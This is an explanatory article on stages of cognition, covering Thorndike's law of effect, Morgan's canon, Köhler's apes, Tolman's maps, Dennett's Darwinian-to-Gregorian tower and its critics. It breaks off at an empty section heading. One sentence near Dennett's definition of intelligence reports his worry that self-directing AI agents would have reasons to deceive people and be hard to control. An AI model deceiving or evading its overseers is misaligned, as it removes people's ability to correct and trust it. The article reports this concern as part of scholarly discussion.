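# Stages of Cognition: Internal Simulation, Hypotheses and Tool Use as Marks of Intelligence

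## What does it mean to sort minds into stages?

Psychologists and philosophers sort minds into stages of cognition by how a creature arrives at good actions. Most schemes begin with inherited behaviour, followed by learning from reward and then some kind of thinking ahead, and several put language and other shared tools at the top. The best-known scheme, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes Darwinian, Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian creatures. His scheme and its rivals draw on decades of animal experiments, and researchers have long disagreed about what those experiments show.

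In many of the experiments, an animal can see food but cannot reach it. Suppose a banana lies on the ground outside a chimpanzee's cage, just beyond its reach, and a stick lies inside. There are at least four ways a creature could come to rake the banana in.

A creature that uses a stick to pull in a banana from behind bars might have inherited the whole routine, because its ancestors left more offspring when they swept long objects at distant food. Inherited routines are often simpler. Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, assumed that higher animals guided by sight need no experience to head straight for food, but that routine fails when bars block the path. The creature might also succeed by accident. If it thrashes about and the stick knocks the banana closer, it eats, and it is more likely to thrash with the stick next time. Or it might work out, before moving, what would happen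 if it put the stick behind the banana and pulled. Or it might rely on somebody else who has made a rake or can show it how to use one. Two of Köhler's chimpanzees, Chica and Grande, learned from Köhler and a third chimpanzee, Sultan, how to use a box to reach hanging fruit.

An observer who arrives after the learning is over will see the same behavior in all four cases. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know the animal's history or change the problem. If the only stick is now far too short, an animal that works out consequences should leave it alone, while one acting from habit should try to use it as before.

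### Conditioning, models and hypotheses

Classical conditioning is learning that one perceived event predicts another. A dog that hears a bell before every meal starts to salivate at the bell, and the meal arrives whatever the dog does. Instrumental conditioning is learning from the good or bad consequences of one's own actions, as when a dog that gets food for sitting sits more often. Classical conditioning could make the caged chimpanzee excited at the keeper's footsteps, but raking would require instrumental conditioning or something beyond it.

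An internal model is stored information about how the world changes, which a creature can use to predict the results of its actions. A chimpanzee has one if it knows that a stick moves what it pushes and can apply this to fruit in a new place. Internal simulation is running such a model forward without acting, and planning is choosing an action, or a sequence of actions, by comparing the simulated results. A chimpanzee that drags a box to the wall, climbs it to get a stick and then rakes in the fruit is planning if it chose the box because it had already worked out the later steps. It is not planning if it learned the same sequence one step at a time through reward.

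A hypothesis is a conjecture about how the world is, held open to evidence, and it is easy to confuse with a candidate action. Köhler once laid four crossed strings towards a banana and attached only one of them to it. Sultan quickly pulled two wrong strings and then the right one. "Pull this string" is a candidate action, which either brings the fruit or fails, whereas "the fruit is on this string" is a hypothesis, and a creature that held it could look for evidence before pulling anything. Sultan seems not to have looked, since in a run of five trials he first pulled the string that appeared to be the shortest route to the fruit four times.

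A tool, in the ordinary sense, is an outside object that a creature uses to act on something else. A creature may use many different objects for the same task. Koko, a chimpanzee of about three, began with a stick and later reached for food with a stone, a piece of cardboard, a rose branch and the brim of an old straw hat. Many writers on cognition extend the word to numerals and words, since one person can make these too and another can use them.

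### The law of effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike ran the classic experiments on learning by rewarded accident. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) described shutting hungry cats in slatted crates with food in view outside. A cat could open the door with a simple act, such as clawing a loop of wire, turning a button or pressing a lever. Most of the cats bit, clawed and tried to squeeze out until a paw happened to catch the right thing. Thorndike then put the cat back and timed it again. Cat number 12 took 160, 30, 90 and 60 seconds to make its first four escapes from the simplest box. It took 11 seconds on the tenth trial, and 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds on the last four of its 24 trials.

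Thorndike interpreted such curves as the gradual "stamping in" of one impulse and the stamping out of the rest. In another box, he opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. Cats learned this too, although nothing about licking explains why a door would open. Over time, the lick shrank to a turn of the head with one or two motions of the tongue.

Thorndike drew the law of effect from results like these. When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection. To keep the law from being circular or sentimental, Thorndike defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about or keep. Timing matters a great deal, and he expected that a cat would almost certainly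 never learn to escape promptly if the door took five hundred seconds to open after the right act.

On this account, the cat does not have to expect anything. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, the animal forms no association between its response and the reward, and simply comes to "feel like" making the response in that place. The food strengthens the bond between the place and the response but is not part of that bond. Thorndike also claimed that the law of effect, together with a law of exercise (connections also strengthen with repetition), accounts for all learning, including what people call imitation and reasoning. If he was right, all learning belongs to a single stage above instinct.

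### Morgan's canon

Thorndike's caution had a precedent in the 1890s, when the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan told researchers in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* never to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. The standard example is his own dog, which learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen this habit begin with a lucky accident, so he could explain it without assuming that the dog understood latches, even though it looked as if it did.

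Morgan defended the canon on evolutionary grounds. If higher faculties develop out of lower ones, then some animals will have the lower without the higher, and a researcher who assumes the higher has assumed what needed proof. He rejected a defence based on simplicity, although people often take the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. He thought that crediting an animal with reason is often the simplest explanation, which is why people fall for it, and that simplicity is no sure guide to truth. He also allowed researchers to explain a particular act by a higher process if independent evidence already shows that the animal has it, a qualification people often leave out when they quote the canon.

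Comparative psychologists still disagree about how to interpret the rule. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, suggested that it may be the most misrepresented statement in the history of their subject. According to OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most now treat it as a principle of parsimony, others treat it as a guard against reading human traits into animals, and several philosophers want to drop it. It is most useful when researchers already know that a species can learn by association, because the lower explanation is then plausible and an experiment can rule it out. It cannot show that an animal lacks the higher faculty, because a lower explanation can be sufficient and still be false.

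### Köhler, Tolman and Craik

Köhler, a German psychologist who ran an ape station on Tenerife, thought he had found behaviour that accidental success and reward could not explain. He made most of his observations in the first half of 1914. In his test, he placed a banana outside the bars of the cage. Nueva, a chimpanzee who had arrived three days earlier, reached for the fruit in vain, whimpered and threw herself on her back. After about seven minutes she suddenly looked at a stick in the cage, fell silent, picked it up and drew the fruit in, placing the stick on the far side of the fruit from the start.

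Köhler called this insight, and his criterion was that the solution should appear complete and take account of "the whole lay-out of the field". Suddenness alone would not have been enough, since Thorndike had also found acts that a single success fixed for good. Köhler was impressed that the parts of the act fitted the situation and one another from the beginning. On the chance theory, a solution is a string of separate movements that happened to end in food, and no movement occurs because of what the next one will do.

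The most famous case is less clear. Köhler gave Sultan two hollow canes, each too short, one of which fitted into the end of the other. Sultan failed for over an hour, even after Köhler stuck a finger into the open end as a hint. A few minutes after Köhler gave up, the keeper saw Sultan playing with the canes. When Sultan happened to hold them in line, he pushed one into the other, jumped up at once and ran to the bars to use the long stick. Köhler granted that Sultan may have joined the canes by luck. The better evidence for understanding came later, when Sultan picked up two canes that could not be joined because both ends of the wide one were closed. He stopped before joining them, looked at the other end of the wide one and dropped both.

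Morgan's canon still applies here, because the apes may have been drawing on past learning. Ten minutes before her test, Nueva had been scraping the ground with the same stick and pushing banana skins into a heap, and nobody knew what Tschego, the oldest of the apes, had learned in her earlier life in Cameroon. Köhler's tasks were also not fairly comparable to Thorndike's. Köhler chose problems that an animal could survey from where it stood. In one of Thorndike's boxes, the string that worked the bolt ran outside, where the cat could not see it, so the cat had little to base an insight on.

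Edward Tolman, an American psychologist, made a different case against the law of effect, using rats in mazes. His chief evidence was latent learning, which does not show until the animal has a use for it. In an experiment that Hugh Blodgett published in 1929, some rats found food at the end of a maze every day, while others ran it for six days without food and first found some on the seventh. Until then, the second group kept making many wrong turns. Within a day or so of finding food, their errors dropped to about the level of the rats fed from the start. Reward could hardly have stamped in the right turns during the six days without it. Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout, and in 1948 he called what they had learned a cognitive map.

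A defender of Thorndike can answer that a rat may find leaving the maze mildly rewarding. The sudden drop is harder to explain that way, but it shows only that the rats had stored something about the maze before they had a reason to use it, not that a rat at a junction runs through the routes in its head. Later evidence for cognitive maps is mixed. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review of a well-known series of maze studies, mentions researchers who by 1996 wanted to abandon the idea that mammals form such maps. Tolman was also less of a rebel than textbooks suggest. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the 1948 paper continued a dispute among behaviourists, the psychologists who explained conduct through observable behaviour, and that Tolman was still one of them.

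The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik supplied the missing account of what it means to try something out in the head. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by modelling. For Craik, a model is a physical system whose parts are related in the same way as those of the process it imitates, though it need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, worked because the pulleys combined oscillations as the sea does. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a train represents the bridge in symbols, calculates with them, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge. Craik wrote that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

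Thorndike's cat has to put its paw on the loop to find out what happens, whereas an animal that thinks ahead can find out from its model, if the model is right on that point. Craik insisted that every model breaks down somewhere. He presented the idea as a hypothesis and admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty. He also saw that this kind of prediction is not unique to minds, since the tide predictor and the anti-aircraft gun's aiming device work in the same way.

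### Three meanings of "stage"

A "stage" of mind can mean one of three things. It can be a step in evolution; for example, learning from reward may have evolved before planning in the line that led to apes. It can be a type of mechanism, such as an association that reward has strengthened or a model that the animal uses to simulate what will happen next. Or it can be a level of performance, measured by which problems an animal solves and how fast.

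In the experiments, an animal's performance doesn't always match the sophistication of the mechanism behind it. An hour after her slow first success, Nueva used the stick much sooner, and on the third test she used it immediately. As her performance improved, her mechanism may well have become simpler, changing from working out the solution to repeating what had worked before. Köhler's Rana shows the opposite mismatch. She held two short sticks end to end in her hand, so that they looked like one long pole, and repeatedly tried to climb it. Her attempt was a response to the problem as she saw it, but it was useless. Cat 12 got out of its box in seven seconds and, if Thorndike was right, did so without understanding the box at all.

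The order in which species evolved is also an unreliable guide to how their minds work. Morgan described three ways an animal's mind might differ from a human one. It might match ours in the lower faculties and lack the highest, have all of our faculties to a uniformly smaller degree, or have each faculty raised or lowered separately, so that a dog could surpass us in one and have little of another. He thought the third most likely, because selection develops whatever a way of life demands. On that view, a recently evolved species can be bad at something that an older lineage does well.

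Much of the disagreement over stages comes from switching between these meanings. For example, someone who wants to assume the fewest evolutionary changes may credit chimpanzees with human-like causal learning, because they are our close relatives and the ability would then need to have evolved only once. Someone who wants to assume the fewest mental processes will credit them with association alone. As OECS points out, both can claim to be following Morgan's canon. The first is reasoning about ancestry and the second about machinery, so a film of a chimpanzee raking in a banana will not settle the matter, because it records only performance.

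## What is Dennett's tower of generate-and-test?

Dennett sorted creatures mainly by the mechanism they use to find good actions. He pictured his scheme as a building, the Tower of Generate-and-Test, in which the creatures on each floor have a better mechanism than those below. Generate-and-test means producing candidate actions or designs and keeping those that pass some test. For example, someone might try every key on a ring until one opens the door. The floors differ in where the candidates come from, what tests them and the consequences of failure.

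The idea grew out of Dennett's paper *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975), reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). Dennett was a critic of behaviourism, but in this paper he defended its central principle, Thorndike's law of effect. He claimed that any adequate explanation of behaviour must include some version of the law, and that we can know this without doing experiments.

### The 1975 argument

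Economists can take intelligence for granted. To explain the law of supply and demand, they assume that buyers and sellers know what they want and try to get as much of it as they can. Psychologists cannot stop there, because it is their job to explain how such sensible creatures came to exist. Dennett argued from this as follows:

1. A psychologist must not explain intelligence by appealing to something already intelligent, such as a wise Creator or a clever little man at the controls of the brain.
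2. Darwin met the same demand for the design of bodies. Genes vary without regard to what would be useful, the environment weeds out the worse variants, and well-designed organisms result without a designer.
3. The law of effect does for behaviour what natural selection does for bodies. An animal starts with more or less arbitrary pairings of situation and response, and reward makes the useful ones more likely to recur. Nothing in the process has to understand anything.
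4. Reward from the outside world cannot explain all intelligent behaviour, because people, and even monkeys, often choose a good action that they have never tried.
5. Selection must therefore also work on actions that a creature has not yet performed. It can do so if the creature has an "inner environment", which Dennett described as a box that gives feedback on events in the brain. Chance variation would produce some creatures with misleading inner environments and a few with helpful ones, and natural selection would favour the few.

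Dennett thought that outside reward was not enough, and an example from another chapter of *Brainstorms* shows why. A man who has never been robbed before hands over his wallet when a robber demands it. B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist who based his psychology on the law of effect, would have to say that reward had strengthened some similar response in the past. But he would have no record of it, and he could not say what made it similar. If anyone had threatened the man before, the response that worked was probably an apology. Behaviourists dealt with latent learning in much the same way. To explain why rats learn a maze without food, they proposed a curiosity drive that exploring satisfies. Dennett complained that they begged small questions everywhere to avoid begging the big one.

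One can accept Dennett's rule against explaining intelligence by intelligence and still doubt that selection is the only process that follows it. Dennett was more careful about Darwin's theory, writing that it may not be the only one that avoids the circularity but is the only one anybody has found. That is a good reason to favour a theory, but it doesn't show that every adequate psychology must contain a version of it.

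In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith offered classical conditioning as a rival process, one that can improve behaviour without generating and testing anything. Suppose that food makes one nerve cell fire, a bell makes another fire, and both cells connect to a third that makes a dog salivate. At first, only the food cell's connection is strong enough to set off the third cell. If the bell and food keep coming together, the bell cell repeatedly fires at the same time as the third cell, and the connection between them strengthens until the bell alone is enough. The dog now prepares for food at the right moment, although nothing intelligent made the change and the dog did not try out a range of responses and discard the failures.

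Dennett can answer that natural selection built the wiring, and Godfrey-Smith agrees that selection has a kind of overall primacy. But this supports a weaker conclusion than Dennett wanted. Selection may be part of every intelligent creature's history, but a particular piece of learning or thinking need not be a case of selection.

### Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures

Dennett described all four creatures in a lecture, *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), and in two books, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" and did not think its floors matched clear periods in evolution, since different lineages probably took the steps in overlapping ways. The groups are nested, so Skinnerian creatures are a subset of Darwinian creatures, and humans belong to all four groups. But when writers call an animal a Darwinian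 creature, they usually mean that it belongs to none of the other three.

In that narrower sense, a Darwinian creature is one whose behaviour is fixed by natural selection and does not improve during its life. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes generate the candidates, which are whole organisms. Survival and reproduction test them, and those that fail die early or leave no offspring. Better behaviour therefore requires a better-built organism. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett borrowed an example from Dean Wooldridge's account of the wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket as food for its young. The wasp drags the cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times in a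 row.

A Skinnerian creature generates actions, tries them in the world and repeats those that are rewarded. The tests are its inborn reactions to what happens next, which Dennett calls reinforcers. Food and bodily comfort make an action more likely to recur, while injury makes it less likely. Natural selection has already filtered these reactions, because an animal drawn to injury and put off by food would soon die. Thorndike's cat number 12 was behaving as a Skinnerian creature when it got its escape time down to seven seconds by clawing and squeezing. Godfrey-Smith suspects that Dennett named this floor of the tower after Skinner instead of Thorndike because Skinner stressed the parallel with evolution.

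Failure is less dangerous on this floor, because the animal can lose a bad habit and survive. But it still has to make each mistake in the real world, and one mistake may kill it. Dennett nevertheless warned against underrating such creatures. Artificial neural networks that start with more or less random connections and adjust them through experience can recognise patterns, generalise and control movement, so simple conditioning can produce impressive skill.

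### Popperian creatures and the inner environment

A Popperian creature tests some of its candidate actions before it acts. It generates them as a Skinnerian creature does, but an inner test removes the worst, and it tries only those that remain in the world. Rejecting an action this way takes a little time and effort. Dennett named the creature after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who said that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Godfrey-Smith traces the phrase to a lecture on natural selection and the mind that Popper gave at Cambridge in November 1977. The phrase can mislead, because Dennett's creature usually rejects a candidate action, such as reaching for a banana with a short stick, and not a hypothesis about the world.

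The inner test is useful only if it agrees with the world more often than chance would. A creature that tossed a coin before every action would avoid some disasters, but it would reject good moves as often as bad ones. Dennett noted that consulting an oracle would be no better unless someone with true information had influenced its answers. The inner environment must therefore contain a great deal of inherited or learned information about the outer one.

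The creature needs the information that touching a hot stove burns, in a form that affects its choice when it considers touching one. It need not carry a copy of the world in its head, and a perfect copy of a kitchen would have to include a stove hot enough to burn. Dennett compared this with pilot training. Flight simulators let pilots learn which moves to make in an emergency without risking a crash, but a simulator imitates the aircraft more literally than a mind has to. Pilots who read a book about the emergencies they might meet would get the same kind of benefit, even if they learned less from it. A copy would also fail to explain how the creature chooses, because something would still have to look at the copy and draw the right conclusion.

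Dennett requires less here than Craik, who held that a model must share the structure of the thing it imitates, as the tide predictor's pulleys did with the sea. A pilot's handbook meets Dennett's requirement even though its sentences are not arranged like an aircraft.

Dennett even counted gut reactions as inner tests. A baby who has just learned to crawl will not venture onto strong glass over a visible drop, even if its mother calls from the other side and it has never fallen. Its fear relies on information inherited from its ancestors. If a rat eats a new food and an experimenter then gives it a drug that makes it ill, the rat uses information from its own past to avoid anything that looks and smells like that food. Both reactions are mistaken, since the glass is safe and the food was harmless, but a creature that errs toward caution usually survives.

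Besides preventing accidents, an inner environment can help a creature make "stage-setting" moves, which bring no benefit themselves but make a good move possible later. In his lecture, Dennett quoted John Holland, a pioneer of computer programs that imitate evolution, on the value of such moves. Chess players make them all the time, and a chimpanzee makes one when it fetches a box to reach a stick. They are slow to learn from reward alone, because the benefit comes much later.

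### Gregorian creatures and their tools

A Gregorian creature thinks better by using tools made by others, above all words. Dennett named it after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, who distinguished two kinds of intelligence by analogy with energy. Potential intelligence is useful information stored in advance, and kinetic intelligence is making good moves. Gregory's example was a pair of scissors, which stores the intelligence that went into its design. Somebody who receives a pair can cut cloth faster and more safely than before without working out how to make two blades turn on a pivot.

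Dennett concluded that tool use is a sign of intelligence in two ways. A creature needs some intelligence to recognise and maintain a tool, and more to make one, but the tool also gives intelligence to whoever receives it. The better the tool's design, the more intelligence it gives. On this view, the stick in Nueva's cage gave her very little, because nobody had designed it. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks they have roughly prepared. Some groups live among termites but have never discovered this technique, which Dennett took as a reason to be impressed by the groups that have.

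For both Gregory and Dennett, the most important tools are words, which Gregory called mind-tools. They improve both halves of generate-and-test. Somebody who knows the word "lever" can think of actions that would not otherwise occur to them, and somebody who can count or write a list can check a plan more thoroughly. Words also let people learn from mistakes that others have already made. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett explained this by the effort that design takes. A wheel is easier to copy than to invent, and most of us know about wheels only because we grew up among people who had them.

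Dennett suspected that words also let us control our own thoughts. In the lecture, he asked his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. People can picture this at once. A laboratory chimpanzee is familiar with men, ropes and dustbins, but he wondered whether it could combine them this way without a verbal prompt.

The psychologist Merlin Donald thought that people can do a great deal without language, and cited Brother John, a French Canadian monk with epilepsy. For minutes or hours during a seizure, Brother John could neither understand nor produce words, even silently to himself, yet he could still operate a tape recorder, follow what was going on and remember it afterwards. Dennett replied that Brother John had first learned such skills with the help of language. He compared this kind of thinking to barefoot waterskiing, which people can keep up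 only briefly and only after practising on skis. Dennett's reply is fair, but it partly supports Donald's view. If words helped Brother John build his skills and he could then use those skills without words, a Gregorian mind does not need language at every step.

In 1994 Dennett added science as a further storey, on which people generate and test deliberately. Language lets them put an idea into words and go back over it at their own pace, much as high-speed photography let scientists study movements too quick to see. Scientists also make their mistakes in public, so that others can help correct them. Dennett said that chimpanzees may be good judges of one another, but they never get to compare their judgments or ask each other for reasons. The roboticist Alan Winfield listed this storey in *Walterian creatures* (2007), a blog post on the tower and robots, but was not sure that science deserved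 its own storey. His doubt is reasonable, since a scientist's methods and instruments are themselves tools that others have made.

### How much must a Popperian creature do?

Dennett classed mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates as Popperian because they all use general information from their surroundings to sort their options before acting. His evidence included latent learning in rats. If any creature is purely Skinnerian, he expected it to be a simple invertebrate. He thought even pigeons, Skinner's favourite subjects, might be Popperian, since Skinner's followers never proved otherwise.

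Godfrey-Smith replied that Dennett had mishandled his own hierarchy, because classical conditioning would be enough to pass this test. Suppose a fish has learned that a certain shadow comes just before a pike. When the shadow appears, the fish hides in the weeds. Past experience has kept it from swimming into danger, so it passes Dennett's test. But it may never have considered swimming out, let alone predicted what would happen if it did. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, is capable of classical conditioning, so a great many animals could qualify for the third floor.

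According to Godfrey-Smith, a Popperian creature needs an internal mechanism that works out the consequences of actions it has not performed. Without one, the creature has a filter on its behaviour but does not carry out the "test" half of generate-and-test internally. He thinks people are the only animals that clearly meet this standard, though some mammals and birds might.

Dennett's earlier descriptions support Godfrey-Smith. In 1975 he described an inner environment that gives feedback on events in the brain, and in 1994 one that favours some "surrogate actions" over others. A fish that simply hides has no surrogate actions to choose between. The tower was supposed to distinguish mechanisms, and very different mechanisms can let a creature avoid a dangerous trial. So it would not be enough for Dennett to reply that he cares about that benefit and that the fish gets it.

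The term "Popperian creature" has a loose and a strict sense, and both are useful if kept apart. In the loose sense, a Popperian creature uses any stored information to screen out bad actions before trying them. In the strict sense, it predicts the consequences of an action internally and uses the prediction to choose what to do. The baby at the edge of the glass and the rat that avoids its food are Popperian in the loose sense. They may also be Popperian in the strict sense, but their caution does not show this, because fear or disgust can stop an animal that has predicted nothing. Latent learning is not enough to meet the strict standard either, since a rat can store the layout of a maze without simulating a route.

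### From one floor to the next

Dennett returned to the tower in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), and the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck responded in *Dennett’s Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions* (2018). She objected that he had described the floors without explaining how evolution got from one to the next. He did explain how Skinnerian creatures arose, with nerve cells competing to form connections and reward determining which ones last, but she found no similar explanation for the step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures.

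She also asked what selects among the results when a creature tests actions in its head. In a Skinnerian creature, rewards from the world select some actions over others. A Popperian creature has not acted yet, so there has been no reward to make the selection. Dennett cannot put a little judge in the brain to make it either, because he ruled that out in 1975. His own requirement therefore makes selection on the third floor of his tower hard to explain.

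Clatterbuck found a similar gap below the Gregorian floor. Suppose a child often hears "hammer" when somebody joins two pieces of wood. The word may draw the child's attention to a kind of tool and its use, but only if the child can already notice the connection between them. According to one prominent view, humans are set apart by their ability to grasp abstract relations that other primates cannot represent. If our ancestors needed that ability before words became useful, we cannot use words to explain where it came from. If they did not need it, we have to explain why dogs and captive bonobos, which hear human speech all day, get so much less out of it.

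In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett admitted that he had "skimped" on the transitions between floors. He called the four creatures cartoons or caricatures. They are like an engineer's specifications, which describe what a machine must do but give only a rough idea of how to build it. He then sketched how the second floor could lead to the third. He suggested that in the simplest Popperian creatures, each option arouses an immediate good or bad feeling, and these feelings rank the options. The rat's taste aversion, which psychologists call the Garcia effect, is an extreme case because the rat learns it from a single bad experience. Dennett imagined a continuum from lessons that are hard to learn to ones that are this easy.

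Dennett treated the rat's aversion as an improvement with a Popperian purpose, but he did not say it makes the rat fully Popperian. An experimenter can easily trick the rat because it relies so heavily on smell, and Dennett described the mechanism as a simple substitute for a model with more understanding. He comes close to conceding that the loose and strict senses of "Popperian" differ.

The sketch does suggest an answer to Clatterbuck's question about what does the choosing. A feeling of disgust can settle a choice without a judge, and natural selection can explain why an animal has the feeling. But the sketch doesn't explain how the creature came to predict anything. The rat reacts to food it can smell, whereas an animal that plans has to react to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so something in it must first work out what that outcome would be. The Garcia effect may not even be halfway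 to planning. According to Godfrey-Smith, researchers have compared it with the way roundworms avoid food that has made them sick, which he thinks classical conditioning might explain.

### Competence without comprehension

Dennett answered that people can start using words before they understand them. Infants babble, pick up words and use them successfully long before they could say what a word is. He thought our ancestors had gone through something similar, so that comprehension came from using language. He made the same reply about cooperation and shared attention, which he thought could have evolved together with language. He was less sure why this happened only in humans, and suggested only that something about our ancestors' social life favoured words with many uses over simple signals such as alarm calls.

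Dennett's general name for this pattern is competence without comprehension, which means doing something well without grasping why it works. In 1994 he imagined a child who watches a weaverbird build a nest and then copies it, choosing the same pieces of grass and weaving them in the same order. A film of the two would show the same steps and the same nest. The child might know what each step was for, while the bird could be following inherited routines, each containing just enough information for its own part of the job. Unusual conditions can expose such routines. When the ethologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to beavers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud, the same reaction that produces an excellent dam under normal conditions.

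Dennett turned the idea into a rule that researchers should not credit an animal with comprehension if they can explain its behavior without it. Clatterbuck calls this Dennett's Canon and compares it to Morgan's Canon. The rule also applies to the higher floors of the tower. Dennett wrote that a Skinnerian creature asks itself "What do I do next?", while a Popperian creature first asks what it should think about next, but he added that neither has to ask itself anything. Each is built to behave as if it had. A creature can therefore be Popperian even in the strict sense, and choose well by running an internal model, without understanding the model or knowing that it has one.

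Dennett later reserved the word "intelligence" for something more demanding than competence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) reports a workshop talk in which he defined it as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". He meant that an intelligent agent has many rules of thumb, none of which works everywhere, and can choose wisely among them. In the same talk, he proposed splitting generate-and-test so that AI systems produce candidate solutions and people evaluate them, partly because he thought that artificial agents able to monitor and redirect themselves would have reasons to deceive us and would be hard to control.

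## Do the stages form one ladder?

If the stages form one ladder, every creature with a later capacity also has the earlier ones. For example, any creature that can plan would also be able to learn from reward. A single species that could plan but not learn from reward would show that those two stages don't fit this order.

Godfrey-Smith applied this test to Dennett's tower. Two psychologists, Russell Gray and Alex Taylor, had discussed a taller version of the tower at a conference in 2015, but worried that any tower looks too much like the *scala naturae*, the old ranking of living things from lowest to highest. Evolution produces a branching tree instead. Godfrey-Smith thought the worry reasonable, but he pointed out that a tree can have a tower inside it. One capacity might appear early, and a second might appear later on several separate branches, but only where the first is already present.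 Many branches would never get the second capacity and would be no worse off. He set aside lineages that once had a capacity and lost it.

This pattern could have two explanations. The later capacity may not work without the earlier one, which would make the order necessary. Or the earlier capacity may be so easy to evolve that every lineage has it before the later one evolves. The order would then be a fact about life on Earth, and an engineer could build something with the later capacity but not the earlier one. Godfrey-Smith did not claim to know which explanation applied to each step he examined.

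### Classical conditioning before learning from reward

Godfrey-Smith added a stage between Dennett's first two for Humean creatures, which are capable of classical conditioning. He named them after the philosopher David Hume, who held that ideas occurring together in the mind come to prompt each other.

To find out which animals belong on this floor, he used a 2013 review of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. Researchers had reported classical conditioning in nearly all the major groups of bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, which include insects, worms, molluscs and vertebrates. The few exceptions included millipedes, barnacles and sea squirts. Researchers had also reported it in a sea anemone, which is not a bilaterian. Reports of instrumental conditioning were much patchier. Bees, crabs and crickets can learn this way, but nobody had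 reported it in worms, spiders or wasps, although spiders and wasps can learn by classical conditioning.

Taken at face value, the evidence fits a ladder, because every animal that learns from reward is also capable of classical conditioning, while many animals capable of classical conditioning do not learn from reward. But the review lists only what researchers have found, so a missing report may not mean that an animal lacks the ability. An experiment on spiders may have used the wrong stimulus, or its author may never have published a negative result. Godfrey-Smith therefore treated missing reports as evidence only provisionally, and gave them more weight in much-studied animals such as the roundworm. These gaps are the only reason to think the two kinds of learning are separate rungs. If spiders, wasps and worms turned out to learn from reward too, the two kinds might always occur together.

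Some cases are hard to classify. Sea anemones that lose a fight become less bold, even in situations unrelated to fighting. They may have learned from the bad consequences of an action, or defeat may have changed their general state.

Some specialists doubt that the two kinds of conditioning are distinct. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, one can say that the experience of pressing has come to predict food, just as a bell might. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs thinks that most experiments on associative learning fit either description. Godfrey-Smith replied by imagining an animal that has only classical conditioning and happens to press a lever. It could learn that food follows a press and get ready to eat whenever another press occurred, but nothing it had learned would make it press the lever again. Conversely, an animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad could still benefit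 from learning that a bell predicts food, because natural selection had already given it a useful response to food.

The reply also suggests why classical conditioning is more common. It may require only a stronger connection between nerve cells, whereas an animal that learns from reward must register what its action caused and adjust its later behaviour. Even so, Godfrey-Smith saw no reason in principle why an animal could not learn from reward without being capable of classical conditioning. The lower rungs are therefore in the right order on present evidence, but that order may not be necessary.

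### A network above trial and error

Godfrey-Smith expected the tower to become a network above the level of Skinnerian creatures. He described four capacities that an animal might add to trial and error, and he put them in no particular order.

The first is abstraction. Researchers trained honeybees to choose the larger of two shapes and then showed them a new pair. The bees again chose the larger one, even when the smaller one looked more like the shape that had earned them a reward. Godfrey-Smith called such animals Carnapian, after the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

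Pearlian creatures, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, understand causes well enough to intervene. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. A Humean creature can learn to expect fruit when it is windy. A Skinnerian creature can learn to shake branches, but only after shaking one by chance and getting fruit. A Pearlian creature can work out from watching the wind that it could get fruit by shaking the branch itself. New Caledonian crows failed an experiment modelled on this situation, while two-year-old children passed.

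Mimetic creatures copy what others do, and some are surprisingly solitary. Researchers have reported imitation in red-footed tortoises, stingrays and, more controversially, octopuses. The last common ancestor of stingrays and mammals lived at least 450 million years ago, so imitation has almost certainly evolved more than once.

Tolmanian creatures, named after Edward Tolman, make internal maps. Godfrey-Smith thought that Tolman had been vindicated by the discovery of place cells, brain cells in rats that respond to particular locations. Honeybees can find their way home after disruptions that would defeat simpler methods, such as following a single landmark. Octopuses forage along winding paths and often return to their dens from a new direction, though nobody knows how they do it.

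A Popperian creature in the strict sense, one that predicts the results of its actions internally, might use one or several of these capacities. Godfrey-Smith suspected that causal reasoning matters more here than abstraction, because an animal can try out an option in its head while noting only simple relations between objects. He thought Köhler's "insight" was probably a mixture of causal reasoning, abstraction and internal trial rather than a separate stage.

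He tentatively suggests that bees can map, abstract and imitate but lack a rich notion of cause, while octopuses can imitate and map but may have little use for abstraction. If he is right, these animals can't be ranked on a single ladder. But his view depends on claims about what bees and octopuses cannot do, so it is less secure than the lower part of the tower.

The network might be simpler than it looks, either because one innovation underlies several of the capacities or because some of them are not new mechanisms. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much social learning is ordinary association in animals that pay special attention to one another. If she is right, copying belongs on the conditioning floors, which would not support Dennett's ordering, since he put learning from others at the top.

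### What happens when copiers spread

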